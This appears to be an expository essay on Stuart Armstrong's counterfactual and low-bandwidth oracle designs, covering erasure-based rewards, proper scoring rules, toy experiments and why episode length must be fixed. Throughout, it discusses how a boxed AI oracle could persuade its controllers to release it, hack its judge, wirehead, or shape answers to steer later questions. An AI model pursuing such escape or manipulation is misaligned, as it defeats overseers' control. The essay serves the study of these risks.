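# Counterfactual oracles and the problems of episode length and reward estimation

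## What an AI oracle is and how its answers can do harm

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It controls no machines, spends no money and has no connection to the internet, so it affects the world only through the answers that people read. Oracles are attractive because people could use a very capable system's knowledge without giving it any power to act. A counterfactual oracle is a version that receives a reward only on the rare occasions when a random event hides its answer from everyone, so manipulating its readers would not increase its reward. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the design, and in 2019 he ran a contest for good questions to put to it. After the first entries came in, he added a rule about how long one use of the oracle lasts and when its reward becomes final.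 Much of the design's safety depends on this rule.

### Confinement and reward

Confining an AI, or "boxing" it, means closing every route to the outside world except its answers. That route has to stay open, because an oracle whose answers never reached anyone would be useless. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, supposes that the box works perfectly and finds that the main difficulty remains. People act on what the oracle tells them, so it still affects the world through them.

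Whether the oracle would use that influence badly depends on what it pursues. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, designers score the system's performance with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to get more of it. A forecasting oracle might get a high reward when its forecast is close to what happened and a low one when it is far off. An episode is one run of the oracle, from the question to the moment its reward becomes final, so later events don't affect that reward.

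Theorists usually add a simplification and treat the oracle as a reward-maximising agent. Such an agent considers every answer open to it, works out the reward it can expect from each, and gives the answer that pays best. Truth comes into this only so far as true answers happen to pay. (Whether training really produces agents of this kind is a separate and contested matter.)

### Two ways for an answer to do harm

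Armstrong's main worry is that the oracle will write an answer designed to get itself released. A knowledgeable enough system might trick or persuade the people in charge into giving it more control. Armstrong also imagines an oracle whose economic advice is so good that humanity comes to depend on it, which lets the oracle demand more influence. He points to informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk a controller into releasing it, often successfully. Games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the idea that a controller who knows about the danger is safe from it.

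A forecast can also do harm when the oracle neither escapes nor lies. Suppose banks and suppliers trust an oracle, and it publicly forecasts that a company will fail within the year. The banks call in their loans, the suppliers demand cash up front, and the company fails. The oracle receives its full reward because the forecast was accurate, although the company might have traded for decades if the forecast had not been published. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because somebody announced it.

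Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, recounts an old debate among social scientists about whether anyone can predict social events, given that the public reacts to the prediction. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a public prediction can still be correct after people react to it. Heitzig's concern is that several different predictions may each come true if announced. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, the true probability becomes 10%. Announcing 90% makes 90% true, and 80% also works, though precariously. All three answers are honest, but by choosing one the oracle changes the startup's chance of success, which the founder had only asked it to predict.

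A short calculation, not taken from Heitzig, shows how an oracle with a reward for accuracy would rank the three. Let the penalty be the squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the announced $p$ is also the true probability, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which comes to 0.09 at 10%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 again at 90%. The oracle avoids 80%, where the outcome is least certain, and is indifferent between ruining the founder and making her rich. The general point, from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, is that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, and a predictable world need not be a good one.

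There is some evidence that people shift their behaviour towards a machine's predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants repeatedly played a game where they could take one box or two while an AI system predicted their choice. The system followed one of two fixed policies, always predicting two boxes or always predicting one, and the researchers did not tell participants about the policy. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose because people's behaviour shifted, so someone who checked only its record would have seen a predictor that seemed to be improving. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed roughly level. The effect therefore ran in only one direction, in a laboratory game, and the system was not choosing its predictions to make them come true.

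An oracle would have to be unusually persuasive to escape, but a self-confirming forecast requires only an audience that trusts the forecaster. People can't detect the problem from the forecaster's track record, because every self-confirming forecast turns out right.

### Assuming the worst

Armstrong assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and can find an argument that will convince its user, Alice, to let it out. He doesn't try to estimate how likely an escape is, because nobody knows how powerful AI systems could become or how soon, whether it makes sense to regard them as agents with goals, how easily written answers could manipulate people, or how careful the users would be. He calls this kind of check the omnipotence test. A design passes if it stays safe however capable the AI becomes, so judging it safe doesn't require a forecast of AI progress.

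The 2017 version of the paper models the persuasive argument as a cryptography problem. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees every message that Alice sees and wants a secret key whose length Alice does not know. If the oracle's answer gives Eve the key, the oracle gets the maximum reward. Eve represents Alice after the argument has changed her mind, and the key's length represents the argument's length, since a longer argument is more likely to work. The 2018 version, by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, uses a simpler model in which at least one possible answer leads to escape, and escape brings the highest reward. This is reasonable to fear, because an escaped oracle no longer depends on anyone's judgment of its answer.

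If $R(o)$ is the reward that the oracle expects from an answer $o$, and $o^*$ is an answer that leads to escape, then $R(o^*) \geq R(o)$ for every $o$, however accurate. A reward-maximising oracle that can choose its words freely therefore has no reason to prefer an honest answer. Increasing the reward for accuracy does not help, because escape earns at least as much. A designer can still ensure that the oracle gets no reward from people reading $o^*$, as the counterfactual oracle does, or make it impossible for the oracle to say $o^*$ at all.

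Armstrong assumes, though, that the box is secure and that the oracle cares only about its reward within a single episode. The safety argument depends on both assumptions, which are generous when the adversary has unlimited intelligence.

The paper's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle (which Armstrong still called the on-policy oracle in 2017), restricts what the oracle can say. People read its answer every time, but the answer must come from a short list that Alice drew up beforehand. A choice among 32 options carries five bits of information, so the oracle cannot win Alice over if doing so takes a longer message. Alice might list the companies on a stock exchange and reward the oracle at the end of the year according to how its chosen company's shares ranked. Or she might list a thousand research projects, fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle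 if she judges that its choice did better. However, nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be, so nobody knows how short the list has to be. The list also gives only limited protection against self-confirming predictions, because the oracle can name an unlikely candidate and make it likely by naming it. Armstrong therefore recommends questions whose best answer would still be the best after the oracle has announced it.

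### From the boxed AI to the 2019 contest

The idea of an AI oracle is older than either design. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed methods of controlling an AI that acts only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow kind of system presents considerable challenges. Armstrong later offered a partial remedy in a post, *An Oracle standard trick*. He advised anyone designing an oracle to run its output through a random process by default, so that the oracle acts as if nobody will read its message. Discussion under the post focused on the fact that the oracle would not actually believe this, and one commenter thought it a remarkably bad idea to build a machine that believes one thing and acts on another. The later counterfactual oracle avoids this mismatch because it can know that people will probably read its answer but has no reward at stake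 when they do.

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, described a closely related trick for supervising autonomous systems. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system that needs human feedback randomly decides whether to consult a person, with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. The probability cannot drop to zero, because the real consultations supply training data and keep the overseers in practice. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $50,000 grant for this line of work under the title *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. Christiano mainly wanted to save human time, while Armstrong wanted to remove a motive for manipulation, but both used a rare random event to make a hypothetical situation occasionally happen, so that predictions about it could be scored.

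Armstrong (2016) posted an early draft of the 2017 paper in *Three Oracle designs*, and the version with O'Rorke followed in 2018. Bengio and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they propose asking an AI how likely an event is, assuming that the AI's answer has no influence on reality.

Once the oracles had been designed, the open problem was what to ask them. In *Contest*, a post from that summer, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for questions that get information out of an oracle without adding to the risk. Such questions are hard to find because users cannot hold a long conversation with either oracle to clarify their terms, and a counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody read it, which is usually not the world its readers live in. Armstrong's own example was a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects.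 The funder commits to picking two teams at random, funding both for a year, and comparing them if the answer stays hidden. The funder then asks the counterfactual oracle which team would most consistently outperform its rival.

The best question for each of the two designs would win $350. Armstrong set aside the other $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. He announced the awards in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* the following June.

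The original announcement already described both oracles as episodic. Each gets its reward by the end of the episode, takes no further questions before then, and has a motive to do well in that episode only. Armstrong's stated reason was "to avoid incentives to longer term manipulation": an oracle that cared about next year's rewards could use today's answer, which people will probably read, to arrange them. After seeing some of the entries he edited *Contest* and spelled out what entrants had to do:

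- Decide how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome.
- Run the oracle only once per episode.
- Give the oracle its reward by the end of the episode, which means that the reward "has to be estimated in some way at that point".
- Keep other oracles off the same problem, or justify why using several would work.

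## How the counterfactual oracle is rewarded

Armstrong's conditions for entrants follow from the way a counterfactual oracle earns its reward. Suppose Alice wants to know how much profit a company will make next year. One run goes like this:

1. Alice defines the quantity she is asking about, $F$, which here is the company's profit. She has to define it completely, because a machine may later have to look up its value in a source that she named beforehand.
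2. The oracle produces its answer, a number $o$, which stays inside the box for the moment.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong calls hiding it an erasure, $E$, and gives it a low probability, written here as $\varepsilon$.
4. Most of the time there is no erasure. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, which ends its episode. Only then does Alice read the answer.
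5. Occasionally the erasure happens, and neither Alice nor anyone else ever sees the answer. The box keeps a copy, and the oracle has no further contact with the outside world. At the end of the year an automatic judge records the company's actual profit, $f$, pays the oracle a reward $S(f,o)$ for accuracy, and ends the episode.

As a formula, the reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

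Under an ordinary reward, the escape message $o^*$ gets at least as much reward as any honest answer, but under this one it gets less on average than the best honest answer. If Alice reads the message, the oracle gets zero, as it would for an honest forecast. If the erasure happens, there is nobody to persuade, and the judge scores the message as a forecast, probably a bad one.

### Why the best answer is an expectation

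The function $S$ has to be a proper scoring rule, which roughly means that a forecaster does best by reporting what it really expects. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the term for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. A rule is proper if reporting the true distribution maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Armstrong needs only a version for single numbers, in which the expected score is highest when $o = \mathbb{E}(F)$, the average value of $F$ over all possible outcomes.

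Some natural formulas fail this test. Suppose $F$ is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the event has a 70% probability, so the expectation of $F$ is 0.7. If the penalty is the distance between $o$ and $F$, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-o) + 0.3o = 0.7 - 0.4o$. This is smallest at $o = 1$, so the oracle would report that the event is certain.

Armstrong's recipe for avoiding this starts from any strictly convex differentiable function $g$, that is, a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere, and sets

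$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o).$$

If $\mu$ is the expectation of $F$, the expected score is $g(o) + (\mu-o)g'(o)$, which is the height at $\mu$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. Because $g$ curves upward, the tangent lies below it everywhere except at $o$, so the expected score is less than $g(\mu)$ unless $o = \mu$, when it equals $g(\mu)$.

With $g(o) = o^2$ the formula becomes

$$S_g(F,o) = o^2 + 2o(F-o) = 2oF - o^2 = F^2 - (F-o)^2.$$

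If the company's expected profit is 6, the expected score is $12o - o^2$, which is 36 for an answer of 6, 35 for an answer of 5 or 7, and 20 for an answer of 10. The last form of the equation shows that this rule differs from squared error only by $F^2$. An oracle whose answer nobody reads can't change $F^2$, so either rule leads it to the same answer.

A designer who wants the oracle to report the expectation has essentially no other formulas to choose from. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviews a theorem, published by Leonard Savage in 1971, that identifies every scoring function for which the expectation is the best forecast. In the notation of *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), each one is a penalty of the form $\varphi(y) - \varphi(x) - \varphi'(x)(y-x)$, where $\varphi$ is convex, $x$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome.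 Reversing the sign turns the penalty into a reward, and dropping $\varphi(y)$, which doesn't depend on the forecast, then gives Armstrong's $S_g$.

All this concerns forecasting in general. The erasure comes in when the oracle works out what a particular answer will earn:

$$\mathbb{E}(R \mid o) = \varepsilon\,\big[\,g(o) + \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) - o\big)\,g'(o)\,\big].$$

Ordinarily the expectation of $F$ depends on $o$, because people react to the forecast. In an erased episode nobody has seen the forecast, so

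$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \quad \text{for every } o.$$

The oracle is now forecasting a quantity that its forecast can't move, and its best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected profit given that nobody reads the answer. The factor $\varepsilon$ scales the reward for every answer equally, so for a perfect maximiser the best answer is the same whether erasures happen one time in ten or one time in a million. (A system that has to learn from erasures is another matter, since rare ones teach it slowly.)

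Alice can ask several questions with a single erasure if the judge adds up the scores. She can also ask which value a variable will most probably take, and how probable that value is. The oracle then names a value $x$ and a probability $o$, and the judge scores $o$ against whether $x$ occurred. Armstrong adds that $g$ must be increasing here. If $x$ has probability $p$ in the unread world, the best expected score for naming it is $g(p)$, so an increasing $g$ gives the most probable value the highest expected score. Plain squared error would not work for this question, because the expected penalty would be $p(1-p)$, and the oracle could avoid any penalty by naming an impossible value and giving it a probability of zero.

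### What the argument takes for granted

Getting from $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o)$ to $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ takes one line of algebra, but it requires assumptions about the random draw, the box and the judge.

The oracle must not be able to influence the draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever the agent does. They prove that an agent that gets a constant reward whenever an unriggable event happens will behave as if it believed the event impossible. This is because its expected reward is a fixed amount from the case where the event happens plus a variable amount from the case where it doesn't, and the agent can only improve the variable part. The counterfactual oracle is an example in which the event is somebody reading its answer and the constant reward is zero.

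The running example is a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people who have wristbands. Human staff check 1% of attendees at random. The robot loses a point if they catch a mistake, and also each time it asks for identification. If the robot earns a point for every drink it sells to someone with a wristband, its best policy is to give everyone a wristband, including teenagers. This earns an average of 0.99 points per attendee, compared with about 0.5 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. If its rewards and penalties count only in the 1% of cases that staff check, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

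If an oracle could affect the draw that decides whether its answer is erased, the result would fail, and the scoring rule would determine which outcome the oracle tried to cause. This is an inference, not a result from the paper. With squared error, the reward in an erased episode is never above zero, so the zero reward for a read episode is nearly always better, and the oracle would try to get its answers read. With $F^2 - (F-o)^2$, the reward in an erased episode is usually above zero, so the oracle would try to cause erasures.

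The draw also has to be unpredictable. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes Christiano on his related scheme, where the random choice comes after the system has answered. As long as the system can't guess the choice, its behaviour in the cases that count must match its behaviour in the rest. An oracle that knew people would read a particular answer would earn zero whatever it wrote, so it would gain nothing by manipulating them or by being accurate. The draw should be unrelated to the subject of the question. If a power cut triggers the erasure, then $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ is the company's expected profit in a year with a power cut.

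Nothing may leak from the box in an erased episode. A technician reading the answer in a log file would be enough to make $F$ depend on $o$ again, in the only episodes in which the oracle is rewarded. If a hidden answer reached a reader with probability $q$, and persuading that reader earned the oracle a reward of $M$, an escape message would add $qM$ to its expected reward in an erased episode. The oracle would weigh this gain against the reward it lost by answering less accurately. Even if $q$ is small, $qM$ could be large if the oracle can take control of the judge after escaping and set its own reward.

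Finally, the judge must be impossible to manipulate, the requirement critics have challenged most. In an online discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant objected that the design moves the difficulty from people to a machine without explaining why the machine would be any safer. If the judge tracks share prices, the best answer might be one that alters the tracking system so that it always matches the answer. Nobody could check, because the design depends on nobody seeing the answer. Another participant replied that the designers can make the judge too simple to attack, for instance by having it compute only the distance between the answer and data that it gathered without seeing the answer.

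The reply is convincing for a question like Alice's, because a program that reads one fixed-length number, subtracts it from another and squares the result has very little that an attacker could exploit. It is much less convincing for questions with long written answers, where the judge has to interpret them.

Another worry in the same discussion was that an oracle might produce a dangerous message by accident while it was still trying out answers. The reward doesn't prevent this, though it gives the oracle no incentive to search for such a message. One participant thought the chance of finding one at random was infinitesimal. That seems right for a long persuasive text, but it is an intuition, and nobody in the discussion calculated the probability.

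### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tested the mechanism on a toy economy in the 2017 version of his paper. The economy has 26 companies, named A to Z, and each company's profit varies randomly around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 23 for company A, 22 for B, and so on down to −2 for Z. The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and in each episode it predicts the profit of a company chosen at random.

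If the prediction stays hidden, it doesn't affect the company's profit. If Alice reads it, the profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the company would have made 6 and Alice reads the oracle's prediction of 6, the company makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$.

Armstrong comments that because 70% and 60% don't add up to 100%, the oracle can never predict the final profit correctly once its prediction is known, unless the profit is zero. That holds for an oracle that reports the unread profit, but it isn't true of every prediction. A prediction $o$ comes true on publication if

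$$o = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6\,o,$$

which gives $o = 10.5$. An oracle that predicted 10.5 would be exactly right, and it would also have raised the company's profit by three quarters. This is the self-confirming prediction that the erasure scheme gives the oracle no reason to look for.

The network learned only from erased episodes. Armstrong plotted two error curves against the number of those episodes, one comparing hidden predictions with unaffected profits and the other published predictions with the profits that followed. The error for published predictions starts out lower because publishing even a random guess moves the profit towards it. The error for hidden predictions falls with training, while the error for published predictions never drops below a certain minimum.

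Armstrong gives no formula for that minimum, but it follows from his set-up. Once the network has learned a company's average profit $m$, it predicts $m$, and its hidden error is the random variation, which has a mean square of 1. When Alice reads the prediction, the profit averages $1.3m$, so the prediction is too low by $0.3m$ on average, and the random variation is scaled by 0.7. The mean squared error is therefore $0.09m^2 + 0.49$. Across the 26 companies, $m^2$ averages 166.5, so the published error should level off at about 15.5.

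The start of the curves also fits Armstrong's description. A network that began by predicting roughly zero for every company would have a hidden error of about 167 and a published error of about 82, so the published error would begin at about half the hidden one and finish some fifteen times higher.

The mechanism works as the algebra predicts, at least for a network that could not manipulate anyone. This network had no model of Alice and no way to persuade her, and it only fitted the data it received. If it had learned from published outcomes instead, its predictions would have drifted up to 1.75 times each company's unaffected profit, even though the network had no motive to inflate them.

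The same numbers show how much depends on the erasure. For an unread answer it makes no difference whether the judge uses squared error or $S_g$ with $g(o) = o^2$. Suppose the judge scored published answers for the company that would have made 6. Under squared error the best prediction would be 10.5. Under $S_g$ the reward would be

$$2o(4.2 + 0.6o) - o^2 = 8.4o + 0.2o^2,$$

which grows without limit as $o$ does. The oracle would announce the largest number it could write, and the forecast would not even be accurate.

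### The same idea without companies

In 2019 Armstrong reduced the problem to a prediction game. On each turn an oracle announces a number $x$ between −5 and 5, then observes a result $y$, which the announcement affects. Its loss is $(x-y)^2$. When the oracle announces −2 or 4, the average result equals the announcement, but results vary far more around 4. A tiny region around 2.5 represents wireheading, in which the oracle gets a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking a person. Armstrong ran several kinds of predictor for 10,000 turns, and repeated the run 1,000 times each for the ordinary averaging predictor and one that chooses whole numbers.

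| Predictor | Prediction it settled on | Average loss when published |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all past results and ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tries 101 values and keeps the best | 2.5, the hacked answer | 0 |
| Counterfactual: averages results from erased turns only | 1 | 2 |

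(The counterfactual oracle's published loss is not in Armstrong's account but follows from his formulas.)

The ordinary averaging predictor got worse as it learned. Each announcement shifted the results, which changed its average, and it ended up either at 4, the more erratic of the two self-confirming points, or stuck at the lower limit. A predictor that could account for its own influence avoided this problem, but it was more likely to find the hacked answer when it had more answers to choose from.

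The counterfactual oracle used the same simple averaging as the ordinary predictor and differed only in the data it learned from. On one turn in ten, chosen at random, an erasure replaced its announcement with a zero, and it learned only from those turns. Results after a zero average 1 regardless of what the oracle had meant to announce, so its estimate soon settled at 1. It gained nothing from the hacked answer of 2.5, because the hack works only if 2.5 is actually announced.

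When the oracle's answer of 1 is published, however, the result averages 2. Anyone comparing published records would conclude that the counterfactual oracle was a mediocre forecaster and that the oracle that had hacked the game was perfect. Users have to judge a counterfactual oracle's accuracy by its erased episodes.

### A world in which nobody read the answer

A counterfactual oracle's answer is easy to misread. The number 6 is what the company would have made if nobody had seen the forecast, but Alice has now seen it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists performativity, the effect of a prediction on what it predicts, among the fundamental problems with oracles. In Armstrong's design, the oracle predicts what would happen without this effect, so the reader still has to work out what will happen with it.

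Users sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the oracle's prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an oracle that identifies future risks, whose users hope to make its predictions false by acting on them. Suppose a dam has a 90% chance of failing this winter if engineers leave it alone and a 2% chance if they repair it, and they will repair it if the oracle announces a risk of 10% or more. No announcement can match the real risk, because anything below 10% leaves the risk at 90% and anything from 10% upwards reduces it to 2%. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecast, measured by squared error, would announce 10%, the lowest figure that triggers the repair. A counterfactual oracle would report 90%, which is what the engineers need to know when they decide how urgent the repair is.

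The oracle's answer misleads readers who want to know what will happen after people respond to it. In Armstrong's toy economy, a moderately trusting audience is enough to make an investor who hears "6" and budgets for 6 wrong by 30%. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* pointed out that published predictions can be arbitrarily wrong, depending on how strongly they influence people and how many people see them. The reply expressed hope that the accidental effects would be small, since the oracle isn't aiming for any effect. But how strongly an audience reacts doesn't depend on the oracle's aims.

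Asking for the forecast that will be right after publication may not be better. *Predicting perverse donors* imagines an AI that predicts a project's profit. One very high forecast leads the owner to cancel everything else and put all the money into the single project that could conceivably earn so much, and the project then succeeds. In a stranger example, the AI forecasts £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and converted to letters, the number spells SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces exactly that profit. The AI could make such a forecast without malice, just because it predicts that the number would come true. Under the erasure scheme, such a number would be a wildly inaccurate forecast.

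A plain sequence predictor, which continues a series of observations, may show how far the two worlds differ for a given question. Christiano asked Armstrong whether such a system could replace the rewarded oracle, and Armstrong concluded that it could. Designers still hide some predictions at random, and they add a marker to the record whenever they do. The system then predicts the next observation assuming that the marker comes next. It can also predict without that assumption, and the gap between the two predictions indicates how much influence publication would have. For the company that would have made 6, the predictions would be 6 and 10.5. But computing 10.5 means searching for a self-confirming prediction, so a cautious user would have a machine report only the size of the gap, rounded heavily, and would never read the second prediction.

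## Why the oracle runs once per episode and the length is fixed beforehand

The argument for the reward formula $R = I_E\,S(F,o)$ depends on timing, although the formula contains no dates. The oracle's reward must already be final when Alice starts reading, since otherwise the oracle could gain by persuading her. The date on which the judge will look must also be fixed in advance, since otherwise the forecast doesn't refer to anything definite.

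### Where an episode begins and ends

An episode ends when the oracle's reward becomes final. In a read episode, this happens before Alice sees the answer, perhaps only seconds after the question. An erased episode lasts until the judge scores the hidden answer, at a time $T$ after the question. The episode length $T$ therefore applies only to the rare erased episodes. If $T$ is one year and the erasure probability is 1%, the average episode lasts less than four days, because 99 in 100 end almost immediately.

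In a read episode, Armstrong prescribes that the zero reward become final before Alice sees the answer. If she saw it one minute before the zero became final, the oracle could get a reward by writing a message that persuaded her to change it within that minute. With Armstrong's order, even an answer that hands Eve the secret key gets the oracle no reward, because Eve learns the key only after the reward is final.

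Armstrong sees no problem with Alice running another oracle immediately after she receives an answer. After an erasure, though, she has to wait until the judge has scored the hidden answer before she asks that question again. The "Debate prep" entry in *Contest* uses this difference. A candidate's team asks the oracle to predict the course of a coming debate, prepares the candidate with the prediction, and asks again, repeating this until she reliably wins or an erasure stops them. Each forecast describes the debate she would have with her preparation so far. At an erasure probability of 1%, ten rounds give the team a 9.6% chance of having to stop early.

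Every question to the low-bandwidth oracle takes a full-length episode, because people always read its answer and its reward depends on what happens afterwards.

### One run per episode

Suppose Alice let the oracle answer two questions in one episode, with a separate draw for each, and read the first answer before asking the second. She would see that answer while the oracle still had a reward to earn. A participant in the discussion under *Contest* pointed out that an oracle that cares about more than the current question has an incentive to answer the first question in a way that gets it an easier second one.

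A rough calculation, which nobody in that discussion made, shows how strong the incentive is. Say that the honest answer to the first question is 6, and that some other answer, a distance $d$ away, would lead Alice to ask next about a steady company instead of an erratic one. The oracle's expected squared error on the second question would fall from 25 to 1. The dishonest answer costs the oracle $d^2$ if the first answer is the erased one, which has probability $\varepsilon$. The gain of 24 requires Alice to read the first answer and an erasure to hide the second, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. Dishonesty pays if

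$$\varepsilon d^2 < (1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon \times 24.$$

At $\varepsilon$ = 1% this allows any $d$ up to about 4.9, so the oracle would give any answer from 1.1 to 10.9 if that steered Alice to the easier company. Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because $\varepsilon$ appears on both sides. If each question has its own episode and the oracle maximizes only the current episode's reward, the gain on the right disappears and the best answer is 6 again.

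For the low-bandwidth oracle, the danger is that short answers add up to a long one. Armstrong considers a case in which six bits are enough to give Eve the key, so Alice keeps each list of answers below 32 options. Two answers from lists of ten options, each well within the limit, have $10 \times 10 = 100$ combinations, and the key needs only 64. Armstrong's example has two oracles giving one answer each, but the arithmetic is the same for a single oracle that answers twice before it gets any reward. It could put half the key in each answer. If its reward for the first answer becomes final before Alice asks the second question, the oracle gains nothing by putting half the key in that first answer.

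Under this rule, Alice can still ask a counterfactual oracle for the profits of 26 companies in one run, with a single random draw for the whole set. Either the judge scores all 26 forecasts and Alice reads none of them, or she reads them all and the oracle gets zero reward. She therefore never reads one forecast while another can still earn a reward. A low-bandwidth oracle can't safely give all 26 answers in one run, because each extra answer makes its message longer.

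When asked in *Contest*, Armstrong said entrants could also propose a series of questions, each asked only after the previous one had resolved.

### No reward after the end

Ending the episode before Alice reads the answer achieves nothing if the oracle can still be rewarded later. One entry in *Contest* asked a counterfactual oracle for useful advice within a fixed number of characters. The users would switch the oracle off, then either read the advice or store it unread. They promised to reward the oracle once they were too powerful for it to harm, provided the advice would have been extremely useful. Armstrong replied by repeating his rule about episode length and reward.

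The promise to reward the oracle later has no due date, and nobody knows who will be around to keep it. If it covers advice that people have read, the oracle gains from advice that makes its readers powerful and grateful, and from anything else that influences how they later judge it. Episodes are meant to remove this long-term stake in human affairs.

Another calculation, not found in the sources, shows that even a small leftover reward can favor manipulation. Suppose a manipulative answer earns $L$ less reward than an honest one when the judge scores it, but brings a late bonus $b$ when people read it. If erasures happen with probability $\varepsilon$, manipulation has the higher expected reward when $(1-\varepsilon)b > \varepsilon L$. The bonus has to be only slightly more than 1% of the loss if erasures happen one time in a hundred, and about a millionth of the loss if they happen one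 time in a million. Users who make erasures rarer so that they can read more answers therefore make the design more sensitive to late rewards.

So the judge can't hold back part of the reward until better evidence comes in. It has to score the answer with whatever value it can record by time $T$. (Whether a trained system would actually stop caring at that point is another matter. One participant in the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* thought it natural for some agents to go on caring past the boundary.)

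### Why the length has to come first

If Alice leaves the scoring date open, the oracle will still give the answer with the highest expected reward, but that answer will depend on when the oracle believes the judge will score it. The three cases below are invented illustrations, not examples from Armstrong.

Alice asks for a company's share price without giving a date. The judge is equally likely to score the answer after one month, when the expected price is 110, or after twelve, when it is 150. Under squared error, the best answer is the average, 130, which is 20 away from the right forecast for either date. A reader can't recover the two forecasts from that average. If Alice's staff tend to lose patience, so that the chance of scoring after one month is 80%, the best answer falls to 118 even though nothing about the company has changed, because the oracle has to forecast the staff's patience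 as well as the share price.

In this example, the scoring date depends on the oracle's answer. The share price is 100 today, and the oracle expects it to be 110 in a month. The judge watches the price and scores the answer as soon as the price matches the prediction, or gives up after a month if it never does. An honest forecast of 110 may never be matched, but a prediction of 100 is matched immediately, so the oracle gets a perfect score for telling Alice a price she can already see.

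This failure occurs even though no person reads the answer. The safety argument requires $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E,o)$ to be the same for every $o$, and erasure ensures this only by keeping the answer away from people. Here the judge uses the answer to decide when to check the outcome, so the recorded outcome still depends on $o$.

The probability of an outcome can change if events determine when the judge checks it. In this example, the price starts at 100, is as likely to rise as to fall, and moves at random with a standard deviation of 5 over a month. Alice wants the probability that the price is at least 120 when the judge checks it. If the judge checks after exactly twelve months, the probability is about 12%. If it checks as soon as the price reaches 120, or after twelve months if the price never does, the probability is about 25%. The probability doubles because a price that reaches 120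 during the year has an even chance of ending it below 120.

Both numbers are honest forecasts, because the hidden answer doesn't affect when the judge looks and the scoring rule works as before. But 12% is the chance that the price will be there at the end of the year, while 25% is the chance that it will get there at some point during the year. A user who wanted the first but wrote a rule for the second would get a number about twice as high as the right one.

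A fixed date is therefore the simplest safe choice, but it isn't the only one. If $\tau$ is the moment at which the judge looks, the rule for choosing $\tau$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}(F_\tau \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F_\tau \mid E) \quad \text{for every } o.$$

Alice can meet this condition with any rule she writes down beforehand, as long as it refers only to events unaffected by the hidden answer. She also needs a deadline, because the event she is waiting for may never happen, and then the oracle would never get its reward.

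### Asking again too soon

In *Contest*, Armstrong gives an example of a well-formatted entry, though not necessarily a good one. The programmers ask a counterfactual oracle for Google's share price next month, and the loss is the squared distance from the actual price. They also commit that, if they don't see the answer, they won't ask this oracle or any other the same question again for a month.

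Armstrong calls this patience crucial. The oracle is rewarded only after erasures, so it bases its answers on what people do then. Alice's behaviour on those rare occasions therefore affects all the answers she reads on ordinary days.

We can calculate by how much from his toy economy, although he does not work out this case. The company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and an average of $4.2 + 0.6o$ if Alice reads the forecast $o$. Suppose that after an erasure she asks the same question every morning until she gets an answer. She then always gets a forecast eventually. The oracle faces the same question each time and gives the same answer $x$, so profit averages $4.2 + 0.6x$ even in an erased episode. The accurate answer is then 10.5, the same self-confirming prediction as before. Alice's repeated asking is enough to produce it, without any attempt at manipulation.

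If she asks again only with probability $r$, and the small chance of a second erasure is ignored, the best answer is

$$x = \frac{6 - 1.8r}{1 - 0.6r}.$$

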